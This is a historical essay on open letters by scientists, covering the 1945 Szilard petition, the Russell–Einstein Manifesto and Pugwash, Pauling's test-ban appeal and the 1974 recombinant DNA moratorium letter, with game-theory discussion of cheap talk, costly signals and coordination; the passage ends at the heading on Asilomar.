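# Open letters by scientists and executives: what they signal and what they change

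## Demand, signal and record: the atomic scientists' petition of 1945

An open letter is addressed to someone in particular but published for everyone, usually with a list of the people or organisations that signed it, called signatories. Scientists have used the form for about eighty years, mostly to warn about technologies they helped to create. Physicists wrote about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s (the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 is the best-known example), biologists wrote about genetic engineering in the 1970s, and since 2023 AI researchers and executives have signed a series of statements about the systems their own field is building.

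Most of these letters demand an action that only the addressee can take, such as a president holding back a bomb or a legislature passing a law. Many signers did not expect to get what they asked for, which makes the letters hard to judge. Counting only the demands that succeeded misses the signers' other aims. But it is easy to say after a failure that the aim was to send a message, so that claim also needs checking against what the message was and who received it.

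The petition that the physicist Leo Szilard circulated in July 1945 is a useful first case because he wrote down his reasons at the time and the demand failed completely. The petition was secret, so it was not an open letter at first, and that explains much of what it could and could not achieve.

### Drafting and signing

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian émigré, had helped to start it by drafting the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. By 1945 he was chief physicist at the project's Chicago branch, code-named the Metallurgical Laboratory. He and his colleagues had worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* that, with Germany close to defeat, "it was not clear what we were working for".

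Leo Szilard tried private routes first. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before it reached him. President Truman's staff then sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that displaying the bomb might make Russia easier to manage. The visit infuriated the army. To calm things down, Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb.

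In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mainly from prudence. They thought that if the United States dropped the bomb without warning, other countries would not trust a later American offer to ban such weapons, and an arms race would begin at once. They estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start; the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The scientists proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and left open its later use against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town.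 Four days later the senior scientists who advised Stimson's committee on the bomb, Compton among them, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, later recalled the feeling of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

By July Szilard no longer believed that anyone could talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, but he thought the scientists should still go on record with their moral objections. In the first version of *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, dated 3 July and signed by 59 people, Szilard (1945) described atomic bombs as a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them "in the present phase of the war".

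In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) argued that "however small the chance might be" of influencing events, it mattered that many scientists "went clearly and unmistakably on record" with their moral opposition. He noted that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although Germans who protested risked life and liberty. The project's scientists risked only the "displeasure" of the people in charge.

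Szilard recalled that few chemists signed the first version. When he asked why, they told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Other colleagues said they would sign something milder, so he rewrote it. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. That was only eleven more than before, but the mix of signers may have changed more than the total, since at least eighteen of the seventy have a chemist's job title. Either the milder wording persuaded more chemists to sign,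 or Szilard remembered fewer chemists signing the first version than actually did.

The historian Kirstein (2001) argues in *False Dissenters* that the demand hardly softened between the two versions, since both opposed the bomb only conditionally, and that Compton was wrong to describe the first as a call for no use at all. He is right about the body of the text, where both versions contain the condition about surrender terms. But in the closing request of the first version, the signers asked Truman for an unconditional ruling against using the bomb at that stage of the war, while in the second they asked for a conditional one.

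Besides the seventy, people at the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed two other texts. Eighteen signed an amended version on 13 July, and at least sixty-seven signed one that asked for a demonstration of the bomb before unrestricted use. Gest, one of the sixty-seven, searched the archive decades later and found about 152 names across the three texts, as he reports in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Two Oak Ridge employees wrote a counter-petition denouncing Szilard as a danger to security. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, the physicist Edward Teller had a copy of Szilard's petition but did not circulate it, after the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised him not to.

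### The route to Washington

Franck and several others had told Szilard that they would sign only if the petition went through official channels. He suspected that officials would file it until the war was over. He gave in anyway, and regretted it. (Franck's name is not among the seventy. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and one other signed.)

On 19 July Szilard gave Compton six unsigned copies and one signed copy in a separate envelope, asking that only those authorised to open the president's mail open the envelope. Compton sent the papers on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Nichols passed them to Groves the next day and recommended forwarding them to the president, arguing that this would help keep the scientists' political activities within proper channels. He assured Groves that the papers,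 taken together, "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". Groves kept them for about a week, and they reached Stimson's office on 1 August.

Truman was still abroad at the Potsdam conference of the Allied leaders, and the decision to use the bomb had already been made. On 25 July he had written in his diary that the weapon was for use against Japan by 10 August. An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Gordon Arneson, the secretary of Stimson's committee, wrote in a memorandum the following year that the petition went no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to speak through their senior representatives. He also stated that Truman never saw the papers.

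Faster delivery would probably have changed little. Gest quotes the memoirs of Clark Clifford, a later adviser to Truman, who recalled Truman saying that he had considered a demonstration and concluded it would not be enough.

### The petition and the poll

The packet that Compton sent to Nichols also held the results of a poll. Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory under Compton, had run it that month at Compton's suggestion. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported that he took five options to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. The 150 people who voted were about two thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he covered.

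| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective for a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Stage a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Stage an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
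| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The 70 signatures and the 150 ballots measure different aspects of Chicago opinion. Daniels knew roughly how many people could have voted, so his results can be set against that total. Nobody recorded how many people read Szilard's petition and declined to sign, so the signatures can't be expressed as a share of its readers. Voters could choose among five answers without caring much about any of them, while signers could only agree, publicly or nearly so, to a text that somebody else had written.

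The questions differed too, since none of the five options mentions publishing the surrender terms, the petition's central condition. A person could vote for option 2 and sign Szilard's text on the same day without contradiction.

Nichols added the first two rows of the poll results and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and concluded that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration first. The same 69 voters, who chose the second row, made up most of both majorities. Which reading is right depends on what they took "a military demonstration in Japan" to mean, and Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing real targets, including cities. Only 19 voters, or 13 per cent, chose an option that excluded military use.

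The poll shows the spread of opinion, which a joint text tends to hide. Szilard explained in his letter to Compton that some of his signers wanted to delay any display of the bomb for fear of an arms race with Russia, while others wanted an early display because they thought secrecy would breed distrust. They could all sign because the petition did not address when to display the bomb.

### Four uses of a letter

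Signers can use a letter to make a demand, reveal what they believe, make that belief common knowledge, and leave a record. The 1945 petition's success varied widely across these four purposes.

The demand failed, as Szilard had expected. His stated purpose was to create a record, and he had more success with that, though it took time. The government declassified the petition only in the late 1950s, and the National Archives put a sheet of it on public display in 1989. Unlike memory, a signature fixes what a person was willing to say on a given date. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) recounts that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. He also told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of the right intention. But in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that he had "no hope of clearing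 my conscience" and had decided to do nothing.

Kirstein lists officials, journalists and historians who misremembered the petition as opposing any use of the bomb. Szilard himself doubted how much it would count for. In a satirical story he wrote, the Russians try him as a war criminal and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck out, arguing that Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

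It is hard to reveal beliefs through words alone, because people who do not hold those beliefs can say the same thing. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, gives the standard analysis. Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous something is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The official wants to match the response to the danger, while the adviser wants the response to be 0.1 higher. If the official took the adviser's numbers at face value, the adviser would inflate them, so the official cannot trust exact numbers. The most the adviser can credibly convey is whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (0.3 or above). If the gap between their preferred responses is 0.25 or more, the adviser can credibly convey nothing. So an alarm from people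 known to lean towards alarm is weak evidence, and it is weaker the more their aims differ from the reader's.

The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to take. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the first kind 1 and the second kind 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the abler worker nets 1.25 with the schooling and 1 without it, while the other would net only 0.5 with it. Only the abler worker therefore gets the schooling, and employers can tell the two apart even if it taught nobody anything. The signal works because schooling costs the two kinds different amounts. An observer learns much less from a cost that is the same for sincere and insincere people. Likewise, a signature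 on a letter is informative to the extent that a believer is more likely to sign than a sceptic.

Szilard told his colleagues that they had little to lose by signing, and the strength of the signal depends on what signers expected when they signed. He was too optimistic about his own case. On the date of his covering letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943, as part of an inquiry into Szilard's security record. Lindemann replied that Szilard's discretion had been "good to the point of brusqueness" (Groves and Lindemann, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, 1945). The risk to ordinary signers was vaguer. Officials later compiled lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important". Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's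 *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers could go on working on weapons, some because they lacked clearance and others because they objected to the work. For a junior chemist with a security clearance, signing probably carried some risk, though not a great deal.

A sacrifice does not work as a signal if other people don't know the reason for it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Leaving was a far greater sacrifice than signing a petition. But officials threatened him with arrest if he discussed his reasons, so he told people that he was leaving to rejoin his family, and his colleagues could learn nothing from his departure.

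Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used the idea to explain public ceremonies and television advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Some products are worth buying only if many other people buy them. A company selling such a product benefits when each viewer knows that millions of others are watching its advertisement, and the same number of private viewings would not give viewers that knowledge.

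The 1945 petition gave almost no signal of the dissent inside the project. The Chicago signatures were on nine separate sheets, and Nichols forwarded them in a sealed envelope, describing the petition as signed by an "unknown number of persons." Gest found no evidence that Szilard ever learned how many people had signed at Oak Ridge. After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the text so that readers would know about the dissent, and Groves had the army reclassify it as secret. This was probably because, according to an intelligence officer, readers might conclude that there had been dissension inside the project.

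In September 1945, 64 members of the University of Chicago faculty signed a separate petition urging Truman to share the secret of the bomb with other nations. The Chicago Tribune reported it within weeks of the bombing and named prominent colleagues who had not signed, including Compton. When a list of signatories is public, readers also look for who did not sign.

### Three firms and a public letter

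Common knowledge matters most when people face a coordination problem, in which each would change course if the others did, but not alone. Suppose three firms build the same risky product, and each can either slow down or race. A firm that races earns 2 whatever the others do. If all three slow down, each earns 3, since they avoid a disaster that would hurt them all. A firm that slows down while either rival races earns 0.

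Each firm would like everyone to slow down, but slowing down makes sense for a firm only if the chance that both rivals do the same is above two thirds. If a firm thinks its rivals decide independently and are equally likely to slow down, it has to be about 82 per cent sure of each (0.82 squared is about 0.67). Without that confidence, all three race, and each chief executive may sincerely complain that the others leave no choice.

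Private conversations can leave firms racing even when each would slow down if the others did. Suppose the head of firm A talks separately to the heads of B and C and learns that both are willing, but B and C have never spoken. A knows that B is still unsure of C and may race for that reason, so A races too. If the three publish a joint letter saying that each will slow down if the others do, this particular doubt disappears, because each has seen the other names and knows that the others have seen them as well.

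Three firms that all know the others are willing to slow down can still go on racing, each waiting for someone to move, unless the letter also fixes a date and defines what slowing down means. The example also assumed that a firm gains nothing by racing while its rivals hold back. If a lone racer earned 4 instead of 2, every firm would do best by racing whatever it expected the others to do, while hoping that they slowed down. Such a firm would gladly sign the letter, and its signature would look the same as that of a firm that meant it. This is the problem of cheap talk again, and only a step that an insincere firm would be unwilling to take, such as letting inspectors in, would distinguish the two.

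If a fourth firm that did not sign can do the same work, the three signers may still have good reason to race, even if each is sincere and sure of the other two. Their joint promise does not bind that firm, as a law could, so even sincere executives have a reason to address a letter to a government as well as to each other.

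## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pauling's test-ban petition

In 1945 the army kept Szilard's petition secret from the public. Ten years later the scientists who wrote about nuclear weapons wanted publicity, and their two best-known letters differed greatly in how many people signed them. In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement signed by eleven people, nine of them Nobel laureates. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's statement, presented the United Nations with an appeal that had more than nine thousand signatures.

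Both men were reacting to the hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, worked out from a Japanese colleague's measurements that the bomb must have contained layers of uranium that produced far more fallout than the official account implied. Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that the British government tried to stop him from publishing. He published anyway, and his findings caused a sensation in the press.

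### Eleven names

Russell had written in 1947 that other countries should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and that if the pressure failed, an early war would do less damage than a late one. The same year he turned down Albert Einstein's request to help a campaign by American atomic scientists, because he thought it useless to try to conciliate Russia. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, traces his later change of mind to the Soviet bomb of 1949, the death of Stalin in 1953 and the Bikini test.

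On 23 December 1954, Russell warned in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", that a war with hydrogen bombs might end human life. More than six million people listened, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. Encouraged by the letters he received, he wrote to Einstein in February that "eminent men of science ought to do something dramatic", as quoted by History News Network. He asked whether they could get "six men of the very highest scientific repute", according to McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. Einstein agreed with every word but was too ill to do the work, and told Russell to regard himself as "dictator of the enterprise".

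Russell wanted famous signatories so that newspapers would pay attention. He wanted them from both sides of the Cold War partly, he told the press, to build a bridge between people of opposing politics. The mixture also made the warning more credible. A Communist might exaggerate the horrors of nuclear war to weaken the West's reliance on its bombs, and an anti-Communist might play them down to protect that reliance. When both sign the same description of what the bombs would do, readers can't easily attribute it to the politics of either.

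There was probably another reason to keep the list short. In 1950 the Communist-led World Peace Council had collected millions of signatures, mostly inside the Soviet bloc, for its Stockholm Appeal against nuclear weapons. A long list of names under a text about the bomb therefore looked to many Western readers like Soviet propaganda. When the Council's British affiliate asked Russell to endorse a similar appeal in 1955, he refused, as Bone recounts in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. His stated objection was to the demand itself, because he thought a country at war would build the bombs again whatever it had promised in peacetime.

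Besides Russell and Einstein, the signers were the physicists Max Born (Germany), Percy Bridgman (United States), Leopold Infeld (Poland), Cecil Powell and Rotblat (Britain) and Hideki Yukawa (Japan), the chemists Frédéric Joliot-Curie (France) and Pauling, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller. Infeld was the only one who lived in a Communist country. Joliot-Curie belonged to the French Communist Party and was president of the World Peace Council. Blitz describes the manifesto as the first joint declaration against nuclear war by Communist and non-Communist scientists.

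Russell had sent Einstein a list of fifteen other candidates, and only five of them signed. *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* gives reasons why several of the others did not. Niels Bohr, whom Einstein had expected to help, left letters and telegrams unanswered for weeks and then wrote that he wanted nothing to do with the plan or the statement. The Soviet academicians praised the idea but would not sign. Otto Hahn, the discoverer of nuclear fission, was busy with a rival text, the Mainau Declaration, which Western Nobel laureates issued the same month and 52 laureates eventually signed. Lord Adrian, president of the Royal Society, agreed with the principles but confirmed, when Russell asked, that the statement was too eloquent for him.

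Russell gave a smoother account at the press conference, saying that nobody had replied unsympathetically and that some scientists held official positions that made signing difficult. Either Bohr's letter arrived later or Russell was being tactful.

A missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition to the manifesto. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist on Russell's list, declined to sign in 1955, but two years later he joined the five-member committee that ran the conferences the manifesto had called for.

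Joliot-Curie nearly dropped out. In April he had objected to a phrase about sudden death for "a fortunate minority", and Russell deleted "fortunate". Shortly before the launch, Joliot-Curie wrote that he could not sign. His deputy came from Paris the night before the press conference and bargained past midnight. Russell proposed footnotes, arguing that he could not alter a text that Einstein had signed before his death on 18 April, though by his own account he had deleted "fortunate" after that date. In his notes, Joliot-Curie limits the renunciation to war "as a means of settling differences between States", which would leave out civil wars and revolutions, and specifies that all countries must agree to any limits on sovereignty. Muller explains in his note that disarmament means a balanced reduction of all armaments, which was the Western position in the disarmament talks.

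### What the signers asked for

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), in the text published by Pugwash, asks scientists to meet in conference, assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction and discuss a resolution drafted by the signers. The resolution urges governments to "acknowledge publicly, that their purpose cannot be furthered by a world war" and to settle their disputes peacefully.

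The Russell–Einstein Manifesto called for the abolition of war itself rather than a ban on the bomb. It argued that a ban would not survive the outbreak of war, since the side that built hydrogen bombs would beat the side that didn't. It still considered a ban worth having if each side trusted the other to comply, because that would reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Abolishing war, it warned, would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

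If both superpowers publicly acknowledged that they had no prospect of winning a world war, each would have less reason to fear an attack by the other. But such a statement could harm the leader who made it politically. Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in March 1954 that another world war would destroy world civilisation. His rivals answered that only capitalism would perish, and the charge of defeatism weakened him before he resigned in February 1955.

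Judging by what he said, Russell almost certainly expected publicity and a conference, and hoped for the rest. He told the press that the statement was "only a first step". He wanted scientists to make authoritative statements of the facts next, then an international congress to adopt something like his resolution, and then scientists to run a popular campaign, which he admitted they were not used to doing. He was unsure even of the publicity, and spent the week before the launch in his study, muttering that it was going to be "a damp squib".

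Editors at the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, had advised Russell to hold a press conference and quietly paid for it. On 9 July journalists filled the largest room in London's Caxton Hall. Russell read the manifesto, with Rotblat in the chair to handle technical questions, and the evening papers carried it in banner headlines. In the rush Russell left Born off the list of signers and told the press that Born had refused to sign, a mistake he regretted for the rest of his life.

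### Pugwash

Within days of the manifesto's release, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, wrote to Russell offering to pay for the scientists' meeting at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Some of the organisers suspected a hoax, since Captain Pugwash was a cartoon pirate on British television. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead, with the Indian government's support. After the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 made them cancel, Rotblat remembered Eaton's letter.

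Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash in July 1957, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on a report about radiation hazards after finding that Western and Soviet estimates differed in approach rather than substance. All but two endorsed the public statement at the end. One of the two who abstained was Szilard, who by then generally avoided public statements.

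The manifesto led directly to the first Pugwash conference, but it may not have been indispensable. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat wrote that he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the main writer of the Franck Report, had begun preparing an East–West conference soon after Stalin's death and had an agenda by 1955. Soviet scientists might well have met Western ones without Russell, though Rotblat himself gave Russell the credit. The manifesto brought a sponsor, a famous convener and a reason to meet soon.

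In December 1957 the organisers voted on what sort of body Pugwash should be. Russell favoured large meetings that would issue resolutions to the world, while Szilard argued vehemently for very small ones directed at governments. Szilard's side won narrowly, so the public appeal produced an organisation that did most of its work in private. Russell later came to agree with the decision.

Privacy made Pugwash useful to officials. Western governments at first suspected it of being a Soviet front. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) describe how officials came to see it as a valuable unofficial channel over the 1960s and 1970s. Some doubts are still reasonable, since the Communist countries sent official delegations.

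### Nine thousand names

Pauling's appeal began with a speech at Washington University in St Louis on 15 May 1957. He drafted it there with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, and about two thousand American scientists signed within weeks. The appeal had one demand, "that an international agreement to stop the testing of nuclear bombs be made now". The signers gave three main reasons. Every test added radiation that would harm people's health and cause more children to be born with serious defects. If testing went on, more countries would acquire the bomb. And a test ban could be a first step towards general disarmament.

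Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then gathered signatures abroad by post, and in January 1958 he presented the appeal to Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general. The usual figure for the signatories at that point is 9,235 scientists from 44 countries. Pauling gave a total of 11,021 from 49 countries in his 1963 Nobel lecture, probably because signatures kept arriving after the presentation.

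The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had warned only that the worst might happen, which was hard to dispute. Pauling's signers asserted that every added amount of radiation does damage, and experts disagreed about that. If testing gave each person an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, it would cause 29,000 deaths among the 2.9 billion people alive in 1958. Edward Teller, by then the leading scientific advocate of testing, compared the individual risk to that of being an ounce overweight. Both descriptions could be accurate, so part of the dispute was over whether individual risk or total deaths mattered more. The rest was over whether tiny doses did any harm at all, which more signatures could not settle. If radiation was harmless below some threshold, the estimated deaths would fall to zero.

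The signers also did not have to know anything about radiation. President Eisenhower remarked in June 1957 that many of them seemed to be outside their own field, and that some organisation appeared to be behind the appeal. The total shows that thousands of scientists were willing to back a ban but, as with Szilard's petition, not what share of those asked agreed. It is even less useful as evidence of what radiation specialists thought.

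The signatures did not all carry the same weight either. The Soviet government had been calling for an end to tests since 1955, so a scientist in Moscow could sign without risk, whatever he privately believed. An American who signed was opposing his government's policy while congressional committees were still looking for Communists.

The State Department had refused Pauling a passport in 1952 because of his politics. In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, summoned him to explain how he had collected the signatures. The signers' names were already public, but Pauling refused to name the people who had helped gather signatures, arguing that they would face reprisals. He refused again at a second hearing in October, and the subcommittee let the matter drop. Because he had risked prison for contempt of Congress, his refusal was a much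 stronger signal of sincerity than a signature.

### Who gets the credit for the treaty

In March 1958, two months after Pauling's visit to the UN, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending its nuclear tests. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. From that November the three countries that then had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) observed an informal moratorium, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In August 1963 the three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

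Some writers give the scientists much of the credit for the treaty. Russell thought Pugwash "largely responsible" for it, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls Pugwash's role in the negotiations "crucial". Neither source is fully independent, since Russell founded Pugwash and McMaster holds his archive. Better evidence comes from Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took part in the official talks. Nearly thirty years later he said that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, was equally well placed but gave the main credit to Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, according to a 1970 report in the journal *Science*. Each adviser may have been right about his own government.

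One Pugwash idea reached the test-ban negotiations. A dispute over underground explosions had blocked a ban on all tests, because instruments of the time could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets suspected espionage. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic recording stations, known as "black boxes", to reduce the need for visits. Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans came down to seven and would go no lower, so the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty of 1963 left out underground tests and needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), makes a good case that such contacts influenced Soviet policy, but the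 black-box proposal did not lead to an agreement.

Two explanations fit the treaty's scope equally well. One is concern about fallout, because the treaty prohibits the tests that spread radioactive dust around the world. The scientists who measured that dust made it a public issue. Kraft and colleagues credit them with a key role in challenging official reassurances after Bikini, and Robert Divine's history of the fallout debate, *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), shows that the alarm pushed Eisenhower towards the moratorium. The other explanation is verification. The treaty prohibits exactly those tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory, so diplomats who cared nothing about fallout could have chosen the same terms.

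Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that public protest forced governments towards restraint. Pauling's petition and the marches of the late 1950s did precede the testing moratorium, but protest did not stop either superpower from returning to atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962. If public pressure was enough to produce the 1963 test-ban treaty, it is hard to see why it could not save the moratorium two years earlier.

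The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the diplomacy that followed help explain the timing of the test-ban treaty, and neither depended on a petition. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a test ban. The talks stalled again in the spring over inspections, but Khrushchev broke the deadlock in July 1963 by accepting the kind of limited ban the West had offered before. His relations with China were breaking down at the time, and Kennedy hoped that a treaty would hinder China's bomb programme. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), places the treaty within a wider settlement between the superpowers, in which one of the main Soviet concerns was keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

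Kennedy's broadcast on 26 July 1963 is probably the best evidence that the petition influenced the test-ban treaty. He argued that the treaty would reduce international tension, lessen the danger from fallout, help keep nuclear weapons from spreading and slow the arms race. Pauling's signers had made versions of the last three arguments in 1957. But these arguments were widespread by 1963, and a president defending a treaty would have used them wherever they came from.

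Nobody can say whether there would have been a treaty in 1963 without Pauling or Pugwash, because the pressures all acted at once on the same few men, there was only one treaty, and the insiders who later assigned credit disagreed. The scientists very likely helped to make fallout a political problem that leaders wanted to be rid of, but the documents don't show that the scientists determined when the leaders acted or what they signed. The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Pauling the Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force. At the ceremony its chairman, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether the treaty would have come about without scientists who kept warning of the danger, implying that it would not have.

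The treaty also fell short of the ban on all tests that Pauling's signers had asked for. Testing moved underground, where the United States exploded more devices after 1963 than in all its earlier tests. Russell called the compromise "a soother of consciences and fears that should not be soothed". Governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not come into force.

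## The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Unlike Szilard and Pauling, who asked governments to act, eleven American molecular biologists asked other biologists in July 1974 to stop certain experiments. They promised to stop doing them too, and their colleagues complied. Organisers of later appeals have often cited the episode as a model.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the added gene each time it divides and may produce the protein the gene encodes.

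### From a phone call to a letter

The biochemist Paul Berg, at Stanford, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the combination in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the idea on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers, but they never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

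By 1973 Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, had a much simpler method. Boyer's enzyme cut DNA so that its ends were sticky and pieces joined easily, and Cohen's plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) carried them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, alarmed participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. He invited six scientists to a meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. He later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts, they would "tell people not to do these experiments".

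The number of signers then grew from seven to eleven, partly through bargaining. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), which draws on the journalist John Lear's account, describes how Cohen learned that the group had included no plasmid experts, feared that it would restrict his field unfairly, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, and later added Boyer and two Stanford colleagues. So Cohen's signature shows that he accepted the text, but not that he would have called for a pause himself.

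In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and his ten co-signers asked scientists "throughout the world" to join them in putting off two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production they had previously lacked, or combinations of resistance not found in nature. Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other self-replicating DNA. They asked only that researchers carefully weigh plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

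They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They proposed an international meeting for early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The letter was a pledge by its signers as well as a demand on others. Cohen and Boyer had become known for combining two resistance plasmids, and the pause on type 1 experiments ruled out some of the obvious next steps in their own work, so their signatures were stronger evidence of commitment than most. The signers also said which experiments had to stop and roughly for how long.

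### How far researchers complied

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. Neither account describes anyone checking, and Berg and Maxine Singer were among the organisers. The claim is still plausible, because the pause lasted only seven months and rivals in such a competitive field would have had good reason to expose a violation.

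Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the type 1 experiments he had under way. The French research agency imposed the moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. In Britain, a committee under the biologist Eric Ashby began studying the question the day after the letter appeared in *Science*.

Some scientists who complied were unhappy about it. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the Americans had been less pompous. A word missing from the version in *Nature* had made the letter appear to ban his long-standing research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann on a suspicion then going round Europe. A colleague told him that the Americans had got the first interesting results and were now creating a "closed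 shop" by asking everyone else to wait.

### Four days at Asilomar

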